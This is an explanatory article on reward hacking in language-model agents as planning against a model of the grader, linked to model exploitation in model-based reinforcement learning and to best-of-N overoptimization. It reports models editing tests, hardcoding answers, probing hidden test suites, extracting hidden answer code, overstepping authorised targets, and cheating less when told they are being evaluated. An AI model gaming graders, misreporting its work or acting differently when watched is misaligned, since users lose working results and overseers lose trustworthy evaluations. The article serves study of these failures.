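# Inference-time search as a source of reward hacking in reasoning agents

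## What does it mean to plan against a model of the grader?

Reward hacking is scoring highly on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may edit the tests. One explanation for such behaviour in recent language models is that they find the trick by planning. On this account, the model predicts what the grading process will accept while it works on the task, compares several ways of getting that result, and picks the easiest. Engineers who build planning systems for robots and games face a similar problem when a planner chooses a plan that works only because of an error in its simulator.

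Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the value of a policy is the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a language model that solves programming tasks, the actions are the words it writes and the commands it runs. The reward often comes only at the end, and is one if the tests pass and zero otherwise.

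For many tasks, such as writing a helpful summary, nobody can write a short program that checks the output, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how good an output is. They usually train it on human preferences, meaning many judgements about which of two outputs is better. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read, though it only approximates the judgements it was trained on.

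A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the chain of thought, the model can try an approach, notice a mistake and try something else. Its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed while it does this.

### Search outside the model and inside it

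Inference-time search means generating and comparing several candidates or plans while answering, with the model's weights fixed. Every such search needs a scorer, which is whatever ranks the candidates.

In external search, a separate program compares the model's candidate answers. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the program samples N answers from the model, sends each one to a scorer such as a reward model or a test suite, and keeps the answer with the highest score. An engineer can inspect the whole process, including the number of candidates and their scores, and can replace the scorer with a better one.

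In internal search, the model weighs plans, often half-formed, in its own reasoning and scores each by predicting how it would fare. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a training version of the company's reasoning model o3 doing this on an impossible programming task. The model considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements. It was judging a plan by the grade it expected, even without an outside program or a list of scores.

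Internal forecasts can be quite elaborate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, handled a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Astra built compact symbolic world models of the games, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Inferring how a test suite behaves is a different task from modeling a game, but it seems to require much the same ability.

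Some of this planning may also leave no written trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra probably succeeds half the time on tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from eight minutes to an hour. Someone who reads only the chain of thought could therefore miss a fair amount of internal search.

### Three objects and two errors

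Three things are easy to run together when people talk about what a model is "optimising for":

- The **intended goal**, $R^*$, is what the designers or users actually want from the task.
- The **grader**, $R$, is the process that actually assigns the score, such as a test suite, a reward model or a human.
- The **grader model**, $\hat{R}$, is the agent's own beliefs about what the grader will accept. "Belief" here means a prediction that guides the agent's choices, and nothing about inner experience.

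The difference between the intended goal and the grader is the specification error. The difference between the grader and the agent's grader model is the belief error. For any submission $x$, the two add up to the whole distance between what the agent expects to score and what the user gets:

$$\hat{R}(x) - R^*(x) = \underbrace{\left[\hat{R}(x) - R(x)\right]}_{\text{belief error}} + \underbrace{\left[R(x) - R^*(x)\right]}_{\text{specification error}}$$

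An agent that plans against its grader model picks the $x$ with the highest $\hat{R}(x)$, perhaps after subtracting a penalty for effort. Neither $R$ nor $R^*$ enters the choice directly.

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the shortest route between any two towns on a road map. The grader is a test suite that compares the function's output with the correct route for certain pairs of towns. A file in the project shows five of these pairs with their answers. The agent could write a real route-finding algorithm, or it could return the five answers from a lookup table.

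| Case | What happens | Agent expects ($\hat{R}$) | Grader gives ($R$) | Intended goal ($R^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | The agent writes a working algorithm | pass | pass | met |
| Hack that pays | The agent submits the lookup table, and the suite checks only the five visible pairs | pass | pass | not met |
| Hack that fails | The agent submits the lookup table, and the suite also checks other pairs | pass | fail | not met |
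| Honest failure | The agent writes a working algorithm that returns the route as a line of text, and the suite accepts only a list | pass | fail | met |

When the hack passes the tests, the agent is right about the grader and the fault lies entirely in the test suite, so this is specification error with no belief error. When the hack fails, the suite has correctly rejected a useless program and the agent has misjudged the suite, which is belief error alone. The honest failure involves both errors, because the agent was wrong about the format and the suite rejected a program that the user could have used, since either format would have been fine.

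A small change to the example makes the honest failure harder to recognise. Say the agent believes that the suite uses only small maps, and in good faith writes a correct but slow algorithm. The suite includes a large map, of the kind the user cares about, and the program runs out of time. The agent expected a pass, the grader gave a fail, and the user did not get what they wanted. Those are exactly the entries for the hack that fails. Scores alone can't tell a failed cheat from an honest miscalculation, even for someone who knows all three values. An investigator has to look at the code or the reasoning behind it. (A failed hack is strictly an attempt at reward hacking, since it does not score highly, but evaluators generally count attempts.)

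An agent's mistaken beliefs about the grader can also protect the user. If the test suite checks only the five visible pairs but the agent expects it to be thorough, the agent will write the real algorithm, and the user gets a working program. A more accurate model of the grader may make this agent's work worse.

Reward hacking is closely related to reward-seeking and metagaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses "reward-seeking" to mean choosing actions according to what one believes the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given.

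None of these implies the others. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reward-hack from a narrow habit, such as always adding the instruction that makes a testing tool skip a difficult test, without reasoning about how anyone will grade it. The planning explanation does not cover this case, because the model has no picture of the grader to plan against. In a contrasting case, they asked a training checkpoint for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. A reward-seeker can also behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. A model that metagames may think at length about its overseers and then ignore their preferences.

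### Two readings of the comparison with simulators

In model-based reinforcement learning, a planner tests plans in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. Model exploitation occurs when the planner chooses plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Applying this idea to language models requires deciding what counts as the simulator and what counts as reality. There are two ways to do this, and discussions of reward hacking often switch between them without saying so.

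On the **specification reading**, the designers' grader corresponds to the faulty simulator and the intended goal to reality. The designers built the test suite to stand in for something they could not measure directly, and the agent exploited it by finding a submission that earns reward on the tests but does badly on the intended goal.

On the **belief reading**, the agent's model of the grader is the faulty simulator, and the real grader is the reality it simulates. The agent predicts that its submission will pass, but the real test suite rejects it, so the exploit is a hack that fails.

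The distinction has a formal counterpart. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes a definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 and builds a matching definition of model exploitation. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

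$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

In words, the two reward functions rank the same two policies in opposite orders. For model exploitation, the reward function stays fixed and the world model varies. Two world models are exploitable if planners using them would rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Both definitions depend only on order, so a grader that gives every submission ten points too many is inaccurate but harmless, because it never scores a worse submission above a better one.

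The specification reading fits the definition of hacking without changes, since $R^*$ and $R$ are two reward functions for the same task. The belief reading fits the definition of model exploitation if we treat the verdict as an event in the environment. The agent submits, the environment returns "pass" or "fail", and the grader model predicts which.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to construct a hackable pair of reward functions from any exploitable pair of world models, but the reverse construction is not always possible. For example, one reward function might reward only action 1 and the other only action 2, whatever the state of the world. They rank "always take action 1" and "always take action 2" in opposite orders. Neither reward depends on how the world responds, so no error in predicting the response could produce this disagreement, and perfect prediction would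 not correct a reward for the wrong thing.

Someone with access to the agent's forecasts could check which of the two readings applies by comparing the forecasts with the scores. On the specification reading, the forecast matches the score, and both are higher than the work deserves. On the belief reading, the forecast is higher than the score. As the agent gets better at predicting its grader, hacking should increase on the specification reading, because the agent can more easily find the places where a weak test suite passes bad work, whereas on the belief reading failed hacks should become rarer.

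Belief error and specification error also need different remedies. The usual protections for planners make them cautious wherever their predictions are unsure, which could restrain an agent that is guessing about hidden tests. These protections do little about an agent that is certain, and correct, that the suite checks five pairs of towns. In that case, somebody has to fix the suite or make the agent sensitive to doubt about what the user wanted. An agent that aims only at the score has a reason to reduce its belief error by itself, but not the specification error.

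### How much reward hacking there is in current models

Real agents sometimes work on both errors in the same task. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its intermediate submissions, the model packaged exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden test suite. It was reducing its belief error, which would let it use any specification error it found. On another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR defines cheating as improving evaluation performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

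The amount was large enough to spoil the measurement. METR usually measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and reads off the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Automated checks and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide how to score them.

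For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on that last step:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | beyond 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which implies that every run on those tasks included a cheating attempt. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR treats all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also believes that the cheating rate depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as the model.

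Newer models cheat less on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluation tests whether models overstep limits, which overlaps with reward hacking but is not the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. In November, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) gave tentative results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

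It is hard to know how much of this improvement is real. METR wrote in June that much lower rates of bad behaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. peralice's results in one environment fit this concern. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the slightly older Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

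## How does a planner exploit the errors of a learned simulator?

The comparison between reward hacking and planning comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and uses it to choose its actions. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that an agent that learns purely by trial and error may need millions or even billions of interactions with its environment. With a world model, the agent can do much of that practice in simulation.

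The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect data.** The agent acts in the real environment, often at random to begin with, and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. **Fit a world model.** A neural network learns from these records to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. **Plan.** The planner tries out courses of action in the world model and adds up the rewards it would collect there.
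4. **Act.** The agent carries out the best plan in the real environment. Many systems then add the new experience to the records and return to step 2.

A planner can search as it acts, simulating many action sequences, starting on the best one, and soon planning again from wherever it has ended up. It can also train a policy entirely inside the world model and then move that policy to the real environment. Either way, it compares plans by their predicted rewards, and many of those plans are unlike anything in the recorded data.

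The simplest planners treat the learned model as correct, so parts of the agent's behaviour can become tuned to the model's errors. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It happens even though no part of the planner searches for errors.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Even if a planner's estimates are unbiased, with errors that average out to zero, the plan with the highest estimate will still tend to turn out worse than estimated, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions.

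*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which every option is worth exactly 0 and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54. Extending the calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000, although the chosen option is still worth 0.

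The general proof takes one line. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat{v}_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

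Choosing an overrated plan does harm when it displaces a better one, which can't happen in the example because every option is worth the same. Suppose the planner also considers one good plan, worth 2, and estimates its value perfectly. The last column below shows how often a worthless plan is rated above it.

| Worthless plans considered | Highest estimate among them, on average | Chance that one of them outranks the good plan |
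|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

The planner's estimates are equally accurate in every row. It chooses worse because it searches more.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value. For three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, with the same noise as before, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when $\Delta$ is 1 and 0.07 when it is 3. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of a mistake in the simulation.) Errors that the options share also matter less, because a simulator that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks the best plan first.

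A learned simulator can be much worse than this example. Its errors stay the same from one plan to the next, so a planner that has found a flaw can return to it. The errors can also be very large where training data are sparse, and a planner needs only one large error that makes a plan look better than it is. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case, in which a decision-maker uses a model of past results to choose a level of treatment. The model is accurate and well calibrated, and treatments in the past data were randomly assigned. Yet the treatment with the best predicted outcome has a true outcome of zero, while its predicted outcome is comparable to the best that any treatment could achieve. The model's accuracy is an average over the past data, and optimising selects a treatment for which that average says little about the size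 of the error.

### A learned game with vanishing fireballs

The classic demonstration uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for this game inside a learned copy of it. They recorded 10,000 games by a player that acted at random, compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, and trained a network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller to survive as long as possible in the learned game before testing it in the real one. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, compared with about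 1.7 million in the predicting network.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some runs of the learned game. When a fireball began to form, the controller could also move in a way that extinguished it, which isn't possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail because they lead to states unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their controller had an extra advantage because it received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning.

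The network predicts a range of possible next frames and draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and compared its score in its own learned game with its score in the real one:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
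| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect in the learned game and slightly worse than a random player in the real one. The first row is a weaker example of exploitation than it looks, however. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, because the network never switches to the kind of continuation in which a fireball forms. Any policy gets a near-perfect score there, so the controller learns nothing about dodging. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, because the controller had to find particular movements that made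 them vanish.

Increasing the randomness made the learned game harder than the real one and its flaws harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the setting that controls this randomness, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one. Too much randomness leaves the controller little to learn from, though, and its real score fell at 1.30.

### A ball through the bottom of a cup

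The Doom network learned only from a random player, which may explain its mistakes. Lutter and colleagues trained their world models on much better data, using 500 episodes recorded at five stages of another agent's training, ranging from random movement to expert performance. They did this for five simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a cup-and-ball toy, in which the player has to swing a ball on a string into the cup it hangs from.

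For the cup, the planner compared 200 candidate action sequences at a time, each lasting three quarters of a second. The "real" environment was a physics simulator, so Lutter and colleagues could run the same planner with a perfect model and see how much of the trouble came from using a learned one.

The planner often failed by trying to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The learned model did represent collisions, and the ball and cup collided correctly when the researchers ran it without a planner. Only the planner's search found actions that let the ball pass through without colliding, so testing the model on ordinary movements would probably not have revealed the error. Lutter and colleagues attributed the problem to the abrupt change in motion at contact, and they found that tasks with two moving bodies in contact were more prone to exploitation.

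Exploitation ruined performance on one of the five tasks, the humanoid. The planner found actions that let the body float in mid-air in the learned model, and it overestimated the reward at almost every time step, whereas the planner with the perfect model rarely did. In the other four tasks, exploitation was only an occasional problem. The most common gap between expected and obtained reward was zero, and planning with the learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the perfect one.

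The study also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well a planner would perform with it. Training models to predict further ahead kept reducing their error, but beyond a certain point it also reduced the planner's reward. In the cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that used coarse time steps, although that model's error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The ball's exact path after it bounces hardly matters for this task, but the model must correctly predict that the ball cannot go through the cup.

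Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe a simpler example of the same failure, in which a plan reaches the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. They argue that planners mostly exploit a model in regions where little data has left it uncertain. They also note that a person asked which route is better at the task might well choose the one through the wall, but a person asked which is more realistic would reject it.

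### More policies leave more room for error

The table of worthless plans suggests that a planner with fewer options might do better. Arumugam and colleagues prove a bound that makes the trade-off precise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its value in the learned model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, $\pi_\Pi$ the best within some restricted set $\Pi$, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy the planner picks from that set using the learned model. Then

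$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\Pi)\right] + 2\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right|.$$

The first term is the loss from leaving good policies out of the set, and it shrinks as the set grows. The second depends on the model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the set, so it can grow but not shrink as policies are added. The factor of two appears because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate a worse one.

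One way to restrict the set of policies a planner can choose from is to plan less far ahead. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when the discount factor is low, fewer policies are optimal under at least one possible world model. When it is zero there is only one such policy, because the agent takes the best immediate reward.

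Arumugam and colleagues repeated one of Jiang's experiments on random environments with ten states and two actions. Planning with an intermediate discount factor worked better in the real environment than planning with the true discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor increased with the amount of data used to learn the model.

### Almost every imperfect model reverses some ranking

A better world model makes the misjudgements smaller, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on a large enough set of policies, some exploitation remains possible unless the model ranks them all correctly. Exploitation means, as before, that the true model and the learned one rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the cup task, swinging the ball over the rim ranks above driving it at the bottom under the true physics, and the learned model reverses that order.

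The theorem makes exceptions for trivial models, which give every policy the same value, and for equivalent models, which put all the policies in the same order even if their values differ. In one example from the paper, the second model blends the true model with 30% randomness. It is noticeably inaccurate, but it still ranks every policy in the family being compared correctly.

Apart from these exceptions, every pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities, made independently in each state. The set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state meets this condition, as do the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

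The proof compares the gradients of a policy's value under the true model and the learned model. A policy consists of action probabilities, so we can picture policies as points in a landscape whose height is their value. Each model gives its own landscape, and the gradient at any point is the direction of steepest ascent.

- If the two gradients point in different directions, some small step goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. The policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. This includes the case where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.
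- If they point in the same direction throughout an open region, no such step exists there. But the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and functions of this kind are so rigid that their behaviour in a small region fixes their behaviour everywhere. The gradients must then agree across the whole space, and the models are equivalent after all.

The argument uses only the shape of the value functions, so it also applies to two reward functions in one environment. Skalse and colleagues' earlier theorem that nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable on such sets follows as a special case.

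The theorem is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It guarantees that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the two may be almost identical and differ very little in value, and a planner may never have to choose between them. The possible loss is also small in the result for nearly optimal policies, because if all the policies are within 0.1 of the best in the real environment, picking the wrong one loses at most 0.1 in value.

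Finite sets of policies are harder to characterise. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from a degenerate case, a designer can always find an imperfect reward that doesn't reverse the order of any two policies in a finite set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example where the matching claim about world models fails. It has three policies. One earns the full reward in both states, one never earns anything, and the third earns a reward in only one state. Their order is the same however the environment behaves, so every world model ranks them correctly. The claim fails only because no two models rank the policies differently, and this does not harm a planner. It is not known whether a simple condition identifies the safe finite sets.

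### Turning an exploit into a reward hack

The paper's construction for turning exploitation into reward hacking is short. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. Now take a reversed pair, in which $\pi$ is really better but the learned model prefers $\pi'$, and define a new reward

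$$R'(s,a) = F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This pays the agent for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. In the real environment, the difference between their values under the new reward is

$$J_{R'}(\pi') - J_{R'}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\left(F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a)\right)^2 > 0.$$

Therefore $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under the new reward but lower under the original, so the pair of rewards is hackable. In the cup example, $R'$ would reward driving the ball at the bottom of the cup, whether or not the ball went through.

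Nobody would design such a reward on purpose. The construction shows that the two definitions are logically related, but it gives no reason to think that an agent with false beliefs about its grader will face a badly specified one. It also doesn't work in reverse, as the earlier example of rewards for action 1 and action 2 shows.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the paper also examines when reversals must be small. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first scores higher by more than $\varepsilon$ under one model and the second scores higher by more than $\varepsilon$ under the other.

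The answer depends on the model error, $\delta$. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step. The model error is the worst such difference over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no disagreement larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

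$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1, the most the agent can earn in a single step, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 33. A model ten times as accurate lets the planner look only about three times as far ahead. A horizon of 100 steps needs an error of about 0.0001.

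A two-state example attains the bound exactly. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the first state, and nothing after it falls into the second, which it can't leave. The safe action never causes a fall, while the risky action has a 1% chance of causing one at each step. The learned model swaps the two actions, so its error is 0.01 and the planner chooses the risky one. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the planner loses 1. At an effective horizon of 100, it loses about 50 out of 100.

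Most models will do better than this worst case. The paper examines two exploitable pairs of models at an effective horizon of 10. The formula allows disagreements of up to 8.8 for the first pair and 8.5 for the second, but the largest actual disagreements are 0.66 and 4.35.

A more serious practical limitation is that $\delta$ is the error in the worst state, however rare that state is. Suppose a ball is certain to bounce off the cup, but the model assigns probability 1 to it passing through. The error there is 1, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 falls to two steps, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. The cup study found that average accuracy on test data can't rule out such a flaw.

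### What the theorems leave open for language agents

The theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions. A language model has a finite vocabulary and can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has a finite, though enormous, number of possible states. Hidden information is more of an obstacle, because the paper's policies choose actions based on the full current state, while a coding agent usually can't see the tests that will grade it. The paper leaves partly hidden environments to future work.

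The condition about open sets is also difficult to meet, because it requires a set of policies in which the action probabilities can vary independently in every state. A language model has far fewer weights than possible input texts, so changing its weights to alter its behaviour in one situation will generally alter it in others. The policies it can represent therefore contain no open set. A program that compares a hundred sampled answers is choosing from a finite set, which the main theorem does not cover. Language agents may still suffer from exploitation, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

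It is also unclear how to apply the safe horizon, because a step could be a word, a command or an entire submission. The same work might take thousands of steps if counted in words and two if counted in submissions. If later rewards are not discounted, the effective horizon is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee for an imperfect model.

The formula also covers only belief error. When $\delta = 0$, it puts no limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan, even if the agent is accurately predicting a poor grader.

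## What happens when search over a language model's answers follows an imperfect scorer?

External search, where a separate program ranks a model's answers, is the easiest way to test whether search alone can cause reward hacking. An experimenter can raise the number of answers sampled in best-of-N from 1 to 10,000 without changing the model's weights or the scorer, so any drop in quality must come from the extra selection.

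### How far best-of-N can move a model

Best-of-N can only return answers that the model could have written in a single attempt, but it changes how often each one appears. Researchers usually measure this change by the KL divergence from the base model, meaning the model without selection. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

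Suppose we rank the base model's answers by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, $u$ is below some value $t$ only if all N samples are, which has probability $t^N$. The density of $u$ is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, and the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

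This comes to about 5.2 nats for 512 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. At these sizes, doubling N adds only about 0.7 nats. The formula is exact only if every sample is different and has a different score. Beirami and colleagues proved in 2024 that in general it is an upper bound. For example, the true value is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, however many times the program samples it.

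Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model would produce a trick once in a million attempts, a best-of-100 search has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning it.

These limits apply to blind sampling, where the model writes each answer without regard to the scorer. Picking the best of ten random plans shifts the distribution of plans by at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence. A reasoning model that compares ten plans may shift it much further, because it can read the task files and find a trick that would pass.

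### Quality that rises and then falls

Collecting human judgements of thousands of answers to every question is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of the answers. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. For each question, best-of-N picked the answer that a smaller model scored highest, and the researchers used the gold model to measure how good the chosen answers were.

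As N grew, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly selection helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and checked it with an experiment up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N, the curve had a different formula but again rose and fell.

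The gold model is only a stand-in for human judges, and all the reward models in the study used GPT-3's architecture. Any weakness the gold model shared with the small reward models would not show up as a loss of quality.

The size of the model writing the answers made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. Perhaps this is because best-of-N gives a more capable model no way to optimize its answers for the scorer.

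The optimizer's curse explains why the winning answer tends to be worse than its score indicates, but not why more search can lower quality. Gao and colleagues consider a scorer whose output is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so more search never lowers expected quality.

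Quality falls with more search only if answers with very high scores tend to be worse than answers with moderately high ones. This was true in the earlier example, in which a planner chose worse as it considered more worthless plans. The estimate for the good plan was exactly 2, so any higher estimate had to belong to a worthless plan.

In a much larger follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the peak depends on the scorer's training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 samples per question, and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and for their smallest reward model they could not distinguish the two. Growth in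 proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

They also prove an upper limit of this form, in a simplified setting where answers have independent, normally distributed quality. If the policy may diverge from the base model by at most $K$ nats, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more search can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly: doubling it takes about eight trillion comparisons instead of a thousand, if $p$ is close to 1.

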